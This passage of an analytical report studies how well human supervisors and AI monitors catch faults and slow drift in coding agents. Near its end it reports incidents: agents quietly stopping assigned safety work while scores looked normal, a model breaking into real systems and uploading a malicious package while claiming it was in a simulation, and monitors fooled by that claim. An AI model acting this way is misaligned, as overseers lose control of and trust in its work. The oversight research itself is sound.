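However, people whose silent defect came before that round's visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time. If alertness had only worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level, but it dropped to 9%. Perhaps a success soon after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start. The drop could also be chance. If the true rate were 39%, one or no catches in 11 independent tasks would happen about 3.5% of the time, but these 11 tasks came from only six people, so they may not be independent. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

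### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, where Claude Code asked for permission before it acted. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). In auto mode, a classifier reviews commands in the user's place and sorts them into safe and risky. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so 110 got past both.

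Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from the vigilance decrement and automation complacency. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A person with real files to lose might read more carefully. Anthropic published the result in an announcement that it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing a large gap. More seriously, the announcement doesn't say how many harmless commands auto mode or the testers blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would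 have scored 100%.

Real users of Claude Code reject about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d-prime would be about 0.8, which is better than guessing but well below the 1.8 for the Belgian doctors' gut feelings. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different people and users reject some prompts for reasons other than danger.

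People did much better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). One group of 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions an agent proposed during a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The group blocked 60% of these and only 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d-prime of about 1.8.

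Several differences could explain the gap. Yan described every action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas each of Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command to catch among many ordinary ones. Yan's participants had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an agent to take. The kind of overreach mattered too. Most participants (79%) refused to let the agent announce their travel publicly, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which a supervisor might reasonably have welcomed.

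A high catch rate can also come from general distrust. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 244 people judged art with an AI's advice. Those who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Some of them had probably just become less willing to follow the AI's advice.

### What approvals and interruptions show

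Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Most requests are for routine commands, so a low rejection rate could be correct. The difference is good evidence that people engage with plans, which makes plan review worth considering as a remedy. But users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they find 39% of plans faulty. It also doesn't show that they catch most of the faulty ones.

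Users report taking more care than the testers showed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, people could pay little attention on average but more to the requests that matter. But the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment should have been one of those requests, and most testers approved it.

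Experienced users give an agent more autonomy but also interrupt it more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

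A change of strategy could produce these figures even if nobody got better at detecting faults. Suppose the chance of an interruption depends only on whether the user is approving each step. For the average to rise from 5% to 9% as automatic approval grows from 20% to 40% of the work, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns when approval is automatic and 1% when it is manual:

0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

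0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Part of this wide gap makes sense, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one. The change of mode probably explains some of the rise. Harder tasks or better detection might explain more, but the figures can't separate them.

Many interruptions are also unrelated to faults. The Decoder lists missing technical context or corrections as the reason in 32% of cases. In others, the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), the user already had enough help (7%), or the user wanted to take the next step personally (7%). A study can only show that experienced users detect more faults if it also counts the faults they miss. Dissanayake and colleagues counted missed faults and found no advantage for people with more experience of agents.

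### Knowing the subject

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than practice with the tool. In its June 2026 analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user appeared to know about the task. Novices reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the verified success rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

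These figures are weaker evidence about hidden faults than they appear. Claude rated users' expertise partly on what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected it, so catching mistakes counted toward being rated an expert. "Trouble" meant visible trouble, such as an error message or a failed test. A session could also count as a verified success because its tests passed, even if the work contained a defect that the tests missed.

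This may be why coding skill mattered a lot in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment but little in Anthropic's data. In that data, 34% of code-producing sessions by software professionals were verified successes, against 29% for other occupations. A lawyer who knows which clauses a contract needs can have an agent write a program that finds them, and can spot a missing clause in its output. A programmer is probably more likely to find an error in the code before anyone runs it on a contract that triggers the error. For the billing agent, the best supervisor might be someone who knows both the program and the tax rules.

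### How developers review agents' work

The experiments show how often people miss faults, and interviews give some idea of how they decide what to check. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025. Most were experienced programmers, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers put effort into instructing agents and planning with them, but they rarely watched the agents work and did most of their checking afterwards.

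Reviewing was hard because they hadn't written the code, there was a lot of it, and each correction could change something else, which meant reading it all again. One developer still read and approved every line of serious work. Others used shortcuts, and each would leave an opening for the billing agent's drift:

| Shortcut | What a supervisor could miss |
|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The plan covers refunds, but the agent never opens the refund file |
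| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct | No test compares invoices with refunds |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | Each edit looks reasonable, and the summary omits what the agent didn't read |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The supervisor doesn't know how the tax should round |

These shortcuts save time, and developers who read everything would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. Some developers also ran the same request through two different agents and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed. This helps only if the two agents are unlikely to make the same mistake.

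Three developers described something closer to detecting drift, saying they became suspicious when a run took unusually long or a conversation had gone on for many turns. One found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent would start doing "random things" nobody had asked for. A long run is a reason to check the agent's work but doesn't show that the agent has got worse, and the right time limit will change as models improve. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, partly to make the results easier to review, so they had little chance to see a decline over weeks.

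### Single faults and slow change

Slow decline occurs in real use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 56 of 695 incidents between people and agents as accumulated behavioural drift. In 43 of them, what the agent retained from earlier exchanges changed its behaviour in ways the user hadn't asked for. But no one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers plant a slow decline in an agent's work and measure how many human supervisors notice it.

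The closest experiments use sudden changes. Liu also reanalysed one in which 100 people solved 30 chess problems, choosing a move before and after seeing an AI's advice. For one group, the quality of the advice dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth problem. The share of their final moves that were good fell from 70% in the ten problems before the drop to 21% in the next five, then recovered to 33% in the last five. Their first choices, made without advice, showed no comparable fall, so the bad advice caused the decline. Of 48 people whose earlier results were good enough to compare, only about four got back to 90% of their previous level.

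The partial recovery suggests that some people began to discount the advice within ten problems. But Liu measured how well they played, not whether they knew that the AI had changed. A person can notice a change and still not know which moves to reject, or can start to follow the advice less without concluding that it has got worse. A fall of 60 percentage points between one problem and the next should also be far easier to notice than the same fall over two months.

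*What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested whether people notice when the model behind a tool changes. Participants searched for matches to historical photographs in eight trials. For each trial, the software randomly chose an old or a new face-recognition model without telling them. Participants had difficulty noticing when the model changed. In a companion study, ten regular users of a photo-identification site could switch between the two models themselves, and the researchers found that such changes led users to form conflicting theories about how the models worked. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested gradual change by giving simulated robots sensor readings with a slowly growing error, but it used an automatic detector instead of human supervisors.

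Results for single faults could understate or overstate how often supervisors notice drift. A supervisor has more than one chance to notice that an agent is declining, but one who never thinks to test classes that run back to back will miss the tenth wrongly merged pair just as they missed the first. A supervisor may also catch a defect and fix it without noticing the drift, as the trainee nurse did by turning up the heat.

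A direct experiment would give some supervisors eight weeks of output from an agent that gradually checks its work less, and others eight weeks of output from an agent that stays the same. Each week, the researchers would ask whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The answers would separately measure whether supervisors notice the change and whether they can explain it. Reports of change from the second group would give the false-alarm rate, which most of these studies lack.

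## Can supervisors of AI agents acquire a reliable feel for them?

Without such an experiment, the best guide to whether supervisors could learn to detect drift is research on when intuition works in other jobs. Gary Klein, who had investigated how fire commanders make decisions, had mostly studied experts with good intuitions, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had mostly studied intuitions that went wrong. They expected to disagree when they worked on the question together, but they mostly agreed.

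### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." Something in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Such a judgment can be skilled only if the setting contains signs that are reliably connected with what is happening, whether or not anyone can name them. The person must also have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

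Some professions that meet these conditions have little prestige. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, test pilots, astronomers, chess masters and insurance analysts. He found that experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. A personnel selector, for example, may wait a year to see how a new employee turns out, and never learns how the rejected candidates would have done.

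Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud less well. Kahneman and Klein think such mixtures are normal and that people have trouble seeing where their own expertise ends. A supervisor who is good at spotting wrong tax rules may therefore be bad at noticing that an agent has stopped checking its work, yet feel equally sure of both judgments.

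A supervisor's confidence in their feel for an agent doesn't show whether that feel is reliable. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy and repetitive. Agents produce a lot of information like this, because an agent's code, tests and report can all contain the same mistake. The supervisor will then feel surer than the evidence justifies.

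### Learning an agent's habits

Zhao and colleagues found that agents are far less likely to act on any warning sign in runs that fail, so a supervisor who learned to notice ignored warnings would have useful evidence that a run may be failing. But the agent may change before the supervisor has learned much. Introducing and then reversing the three faults behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 changed the agent six times in 47 days.

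After a change like this, a supervisor's sense of what is normal can lead to both false alarms and missed errors. A new model may write shorter summaries for harmless reasons. It may also make mistakes that the old one never made, which the supervisor has no reason to look for.

Feedback is also slow. Suppose the billing agent's supervisor reads 50 edits a week, 4% of them contain a silent defect, and the supervisor eventually learns about half of those defects. That gives the supervisor one confirmed defect a week, or only eight per model if the operator installs a new model every eight weeks.

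Eight cases are too few to separate real signs from coincidences. A useless sign, such as a summary without a list of files, might appear in a quarter of all edits, whether or not they contain a defect. By chance alone, it would appear in at least four of the eight defective edits about 11% of the time, making it look at least twice as common in bad work as in good. A supervisor who tracked 20 such signs would, on average, mistake about two of them for real ones.

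In some settings, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing between patients, and so infected them, which made the predictions seem correct. Supervisors can also produce false confirmation, though less harmfully, by checking only the work they already distrust. Suppose one edit in 20 is faulty, whatever its subject. A supervisor who distrusts the agent's work on refunds and checks 40 refund edits will find about two faults. If they check nothing else, the agent will seem especially weak on refunds.

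Fluent writing also hides some of the usual signs of careless work. A tired colleague may leave typos and half-finished comments, which prompt a reviewer to read the rest more closely. A language model can write equally tidy code whether or not it has checked the relevant files. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers who used coding agents. The engineers' most common concern, shared by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review. The trace has better signs, since it shows which files the agent opened and which warnings it ignored, but it takes longer to read than the finished edit.

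### Knowing the work instead

Much of what a supervisor needs to know doesn't change when the model does. A full refund should still cancel the original charge, and customers still want correct invoices. The two kinds of knowledge compare as follows:

| | The billing agent's habits | Billing and tax |
|---|---|---|
| How long the knowledge lasts | Until the next important change to the model or harness | Often years, and governments usually announce new tax rules in advance |
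| Time available to practise | Weeks | A career, including years before the agent arrived |
| Source of feedback | Defects that someone happens to find | Also accounts that don't balance, audits and customers' questions |
| Typical warning sign | "It used to read more files than this" | "Nobody has checked what this does to refunds" |

Knowledge of the work should therefore transfer better to a new model. This is consistent with the finding that programming skill predicted who fixed silent defects, while experience with agents did not. But that experiment did not follow the same supervisors from one model to the next, so it doesn't establish that this knowledge transfers better.

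A supervisor who knows the work but not the agent will still miss some things. They may catch a wrong refund without realising that it is the fifth this month, or that all five came after the same update. They may also waste time checking what the agent reliably gets right. Some general knowledge about agents, such as that a summary can omit a rule or that the tests an agent writes may share its mistakes, probably stays useful longer than knowledge of a particular model. Supervisors therefore seem able to acquire a reliable feel for billing, but their feel for one version of an agent will often be out of date by the time it is reliable.

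### Bainbridge's ironies

People usually learn a job by doing it, which a supervisor no longer does. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and aircraft, that automation can therefore weaken the skills of the people it still depends on.

Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave people with whatever they couldn't automate, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, and unused skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Taking over when something has already gone wrong also calls for more skill than usual.

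Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching can't replace this. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

People become worse at noticing problems the longer they monitor a system (the vigilance decrement), so designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer takes more into account than a person can, the operator can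 judge only whether the results seem acceptable.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. An agent that retries a failing command until it works and then reports success hides a problem in much the same way.

The first people to supervise an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, but their successors won't. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give people the least practice. She suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator.

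Some of this applies only loosely to agents, because a supervisor can usually pause an agent and think for an hour, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft. The point about generations applies much more directly. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 people, 20 of whom had been programming for at least eight years and so had learned before coding agents existed. Evidence that today's supervisors can catch an agent's mistakes is only weak evidence that people who have never done the work themselves will be able to.

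*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Neither work measured how quickly a skilled person loses the ability to detect something after a machine starts helping.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen on some days and was switched off on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

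In the three months before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done on days when the AI was off. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani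 also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking, which might have helped test both ideas.

The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. Doctors then found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% from before they had any AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about eight points on average, which would have brought the rate to around 36% from an unchanged starting point. Something such as the workload or a different mix of patients may therefore have lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because using it makes doctors worse on the days without it.

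Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) were among the critics who wrote to the journal, in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a machine reliably finds growths, doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Three of the original researchers replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

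*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, has since tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and counted the colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

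| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's detection without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary. That would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits better than it would fit a lasting loss of skill.

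The two results also conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the Norwegian trial couldn't detect a loss limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been less serious ones.

A three-year study of 53 doctors who worked both with and without AI was more reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. But three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The Polish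 study is a reason for companies to measure how well supervisors work without help, but not a good estimate of how much skill they will lose.

### Developers and their own code

A programmer who hands work to an agent can come to understand the program less well without becoming a worse programmer. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this cognitive debt, the gradual loss of the understanding that people need to explain, evaluate and maintain a project. The idea draws on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that programmers build a theory of how a system works by working on it. They have less opportunity to build one when they accept changes without tracing how these fit into the system.

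A supervisor's knowledge of the codebase can become outdated because the agent keeps changing the code. At 50 edits a week, the billing agent makes 2,600 edits a year, and a supervisor who reads a tenth of them never sees the other 2,340. The supervisor might remember the program perfectly as it was in January and be wrong about it by December. Knowledge of tax rules and customers doesn't become outdated in this way, because the agent can't change them.

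In Shukla and colleagues' survey, 12 of the 21 developers named losing their own understanding of the code as a leading concern, almost as many as named subtle bugs. The survey did not measure how much understanding anyone had lost.

Chou and colleagues did measure understanding, in an experiment with 16 developers who used an agent for three tasks, each building on the last. Half worked only through a chat window. The others also had a diagram of the project that updated whenever the agent changed the code. Everyone finished the tasks, and the two groups scored similarly on the main test of how well they understood the project. Those with the diagram better understood how the project's parts were related, but found the work more mentally demanding and trusted the agent less. Since nobody wrote the code by hand, the experiment can't show how much understanding people lose by delegating. With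 eight people in each group, it could also have missed a moderate benefit from the diagram.

### Teaching people what to notice

Kahneman and Klein report that the training programme based on the neonatal nurses' signs spread widely through the profession, but they give no figures for whether nurses who took it caught infections sooner. Making a tacit sign explicit is an achievement, but someone who learns the sign from a list may still not recognise it in a baby.

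Colonoscopy studies offer some evidence on whether people learn to spot signs better when software points them out. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps more often while the AI marked them. After they stopped using it, their combined rate was still above its starting level, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in that last phase, compared with 299 of 678 in the first. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, almost no change remained, so the doctors' own skill had not measurably improved. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluding that trainees who began with AI went on to perform better colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

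The training material also matters. Bainbridge cites research in which trainees learned to recognise some faults from simple pictures of a control panel, if the faults showed in the panel's steady appearance. They needed a dynamic simulator for faults that appear as changes over time. By the same reasoning, a collection of bad edits might teach supervisors to recognise a bad edit, but they would probably need to follow an agent's work over several weeks to learn what drift looks like. Bainbridge adds that recognition training isn't enough for unfamiliar faults, for which people need general strategies.

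A company could build such exercises from old traces. It would show supervisors several weeks of work in an afternoon, ask whether anything had changed, and then tell them what had happened. Exercises containing 20 defects would give supervisors as much feedback as 20 weeks of ordinary work with one confirmed defect a week. People in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did better after feedback, but perhaps partly because they had learned to expect faults. The exercises should therefore include plenty of sound work and count false alarms. Supervisors would also learn the habits of an old model from old traces, unless the company chose faults that any model might make.

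Once supervisors can name the signs they rely on, software may apply them better than they do. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg used the diagnoses that 29 clinicians had made from patients' personality tests to build a formula imitating each clinician. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians. They contained no extra knowledge, but they weighted the evidence the same way every time. A formula built from a good supervisor's judgments could score every edit, including those that nobody has time to read. However, Kahneman and Klein warn that such formulas depend on stable conditions, so a new model could make both the formula and the supervisor's feel for the agent obsolete. The formula would still produce scores, so someone who knows the work would have to notice that they had become meaningless.

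## What happens when one person supervises many agents?

A supervisor who knows billing and tax well still has only about 40 working hours a week, and a company saves more money the more agents it gives each person. Robotics researchers studied this trade-off long before language models could do useful work. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can run, which they called fan-out:

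number of robots = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to correct it. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to ten others while it works. One person can therefore supervise an estimated 30/3 + 1, or 11, agents.

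### Tests with operators of several vehicles

With 11 agents, the supervisor would have no free time, because 11 interactions of three minutes fill the 33-minute cycle. People perform badly under such a load. In a 2007 experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. Under that limit, the supervisor in the example could handle seven agents.

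Vehicles also lose time waiting for their operator. In 2008, Cummings and Paul Mitchell added this to the model for one person controlling several drones:

number of drones = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, is still working out what this one was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. In one simulation, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and failing to notice caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, failing to notice reduced capacity by 36%. If each agent in the example waited 12 minutes on average, the estimate would fall from 11 agents to three.

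### Why the estimate fails for drift

An agent that stops to ask for permission gives its supervisor something to notice, even if the supervisor notices it late. A drifting agent keeps working without asking for anything, so the wait before its supervisor notices could last weeks. The formula then gives about one agent per supervisor, but even someone supervising a single agent might not notice the drift.

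Drift can also make the estimate rise. Suppose a compaction removes the billing agent's rule about asking before it changes refund files. The agent now interrupts its supervisor less often, so it seems able to work alone for 60 minutes instead of 30. The estimate rises from 11 agents to 21, which gives the company a reason to assign the supervisor ten more agents when the billing agent needs more attention.

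The estimate also depends on what counts as an interaction. Answering an agent's question may take only three minutes, but reading everything from a typical Claude Code session takes about 40. Using 40 minutes instead of three in the formula lowers the estimate from 11 agents to 1.75, which means one person couldn't keep up with reading the work of two agents.

### How many runs someone would have to read

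A supervisor of many agents can therefore read only a sample of their work. The chance of catching a fault at least once is

1 − (1 − p × c)ⁿ

Here p is the share of runs that contain the fault, c is the chance that the reader catches it in a run that does, and n is the number of runs read. If p is 2% and c is 40%, each reading has a 0.8% chance of catching the fault. The 40% is about the rate for silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Fifty readings give a 33% chance of at least one catch, and about 287 are needed for a 90% chance. At 40 minutes each, 50 readings take 33 hours and 287 take 191 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

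The number of readings needed depends heavily on the catch rate. At 75%, the rate for the ignored refunds in that experiment, the supervisor would need about 150 readings for a 90% chance. At 8%, the rate for the wrongly merged classes, the supervisor would need about 1,380.

Even these figures may be optimistic, because the formula treats each reading as an independent chance to catch the fault. A catch rate of 40% could mean that four in ten supervisors would always recognise the fault and the other six never would. A randomly chosen supervisor would then have at most a 40% chance of catching it, even after reading thousands of runs.

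If an error in shared instructions gives all of a company's agents the same fault, 287 readings from anywhere in the fleet give a 90% chance of catching it. The formula doesn't include the number of agents, so the chance is the same whether the company has three or 3,000.

A fault in only one agent takes far more reading to catch. If the supervisor spreads 287 readings evenly across 30 agents, fewer than ten will come from the faulty one, and the chance of catching the fault falls to about 7%. To have a 90% chance of catching it whichever agent is faulty, the supervisor would need 287 readings from each agent, or 8,610 in total, which would take almost three years of full-time reading.

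A supervisor can detect drift in one agent more easily by comparing it with the others than by remembering how it used to work. If 29 agents doing similar work read about 12 files per edit and the thirtieth reads three, the supervisor can pick it out. But comparison fails when all the agents change together. If a new model makes all 30 read three files per edit, none of them will look unusual.

### From one error to a trend

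Catching one error is only weak evidence that the agents have got worse. Suppose a supervisor reads 50 runs and notices every fault. If the fault has always appeared in 1% of runs, the supervisor will catch it exactly once about 31% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 2%, this will happen about 37% of the time.

Counting alone would be an impractical way to establish the change. A supervisor would need about 4,600 readings from before the change and 4,600 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

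People can sometimes recognise a trend from far fewer cases by noticing what they have in common. Three refund errors that all follow an unopened file may lead a supervisor to suspect that the agents have stopped checking. But the supervisor would still need about 665 readings for a 90% chance of catching at least three such errors. At 50 readings a week, they would catch about one every two and a half weeks, mixed in with unrelated errors from other agents. A supervisor who corrects each error and moves on may never notice the pattern.

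### What scores and summaries leave out

If 30 agents each complete one typical session a day, they produce about 300,000 words, which would take 20 hours to read. Reading a 100-word summary of each session would take 12 minutes. Nobody could follow that many agents without summaries or scores.

However, whoever writes a summary decides what matters before the supervisor sees anything. A summary of the trainee nurse's shift might have read "temperature low four times, incubator adjusted", which preserves the trend but leaves out the mottled skin and the heel that kept bleeding. Tacit detection often depends on details like these, which nobody has yet identified as signs, so an AI model may well leave them out of a summary.

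Summaries can also hide a slow decline by treating each run separately. An unopened file, a vague comment and a skipped test may each be too minor to mention. If they occur in three different runs, all three summaries can be reasonable, and the supervisor won't see the signs together. A score leaves out even more, since it can stay the same while the way the agent works changes.

Anthropic described such a case in its August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, several Claude agents shared a notebook while working on a safety experiment. They had to find training data that looked harmless to monitoring systems but would make a model trained on it misbehave. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and mainly followed automated scores, summaries, and the datasets the agents produced.

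One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was concerned that the task amounted to getting data past safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and recorded this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

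The researchers had been looking at results and missed a written statement that part of the work had stopped. A person noticed the problem from the pace of the work but needed to read the notebook to understand it. This case was easier than most drift because the agent had written down its decision, so nobody had to infer it from what the agents were no longer doing.

According to the commentary, Anthropic argues in its risk report that people would notice a severe slowdown in a project, and that researchers are still involved enough to be sceptical of what models produce. The notebook case partly supports this, since someone became suspicious within three days. But that person needed some idea of how fast the work should have gone. A supervisor following 30 projects, or a kind of research that nobody has done before, would have less basis for estimating that.

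### What AI monitors add

A company can also have AI models read the traces and send the suspicious ones to people. Anthropic does this with its own employees' use of Claude, according to details quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi. For most internal users, one monitor reads all of Claude's extended-reasoning output in the most common agent harnesses. Another reads a quarter of the exchanges in common coding harnesses where the agent might take a consequential action. The monitors read only 0.2% of some other traffic. A second stage filters out likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining runs each week.

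Fifty readings gave only a 33% chance of a catch in the earlier example, but a monitor can greatly improve the odds by choosing which runs people read. For example, a company's agents might complete 10,000 runs in a week, of which 200 contain the fault. The monitor flags 5% of the sound runs, and a person reads 50 of the flagged runs at random, again catching 40% of the instances they read:

| How the monitor rates the faulty runs | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Chance that the person catches the fault at least once |
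|---|---|---|---|
| More suspicious than sound ones | 160 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 99% |
| The same as sound ones | 10 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 33% |
| Less suspicious than sound ones | 2 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 8% |

A good monitor helps a supervisor find far more faults in the same amount of reading. But if each step of a drifting agent's work looks acceptable, a monitor that checks one run at a time may be no better than random selection at choosing which runs the supervisor should read. A monitor that rates faulty runs as less suspicious than sound ones is worse than random selection, because it directs the supervisor away from the faults.

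Anthropic saw something like the bottom row when it tested its newer monitors on records of earlier incidents. Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of hacking skill. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the case that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because they accepted the model's explanation.

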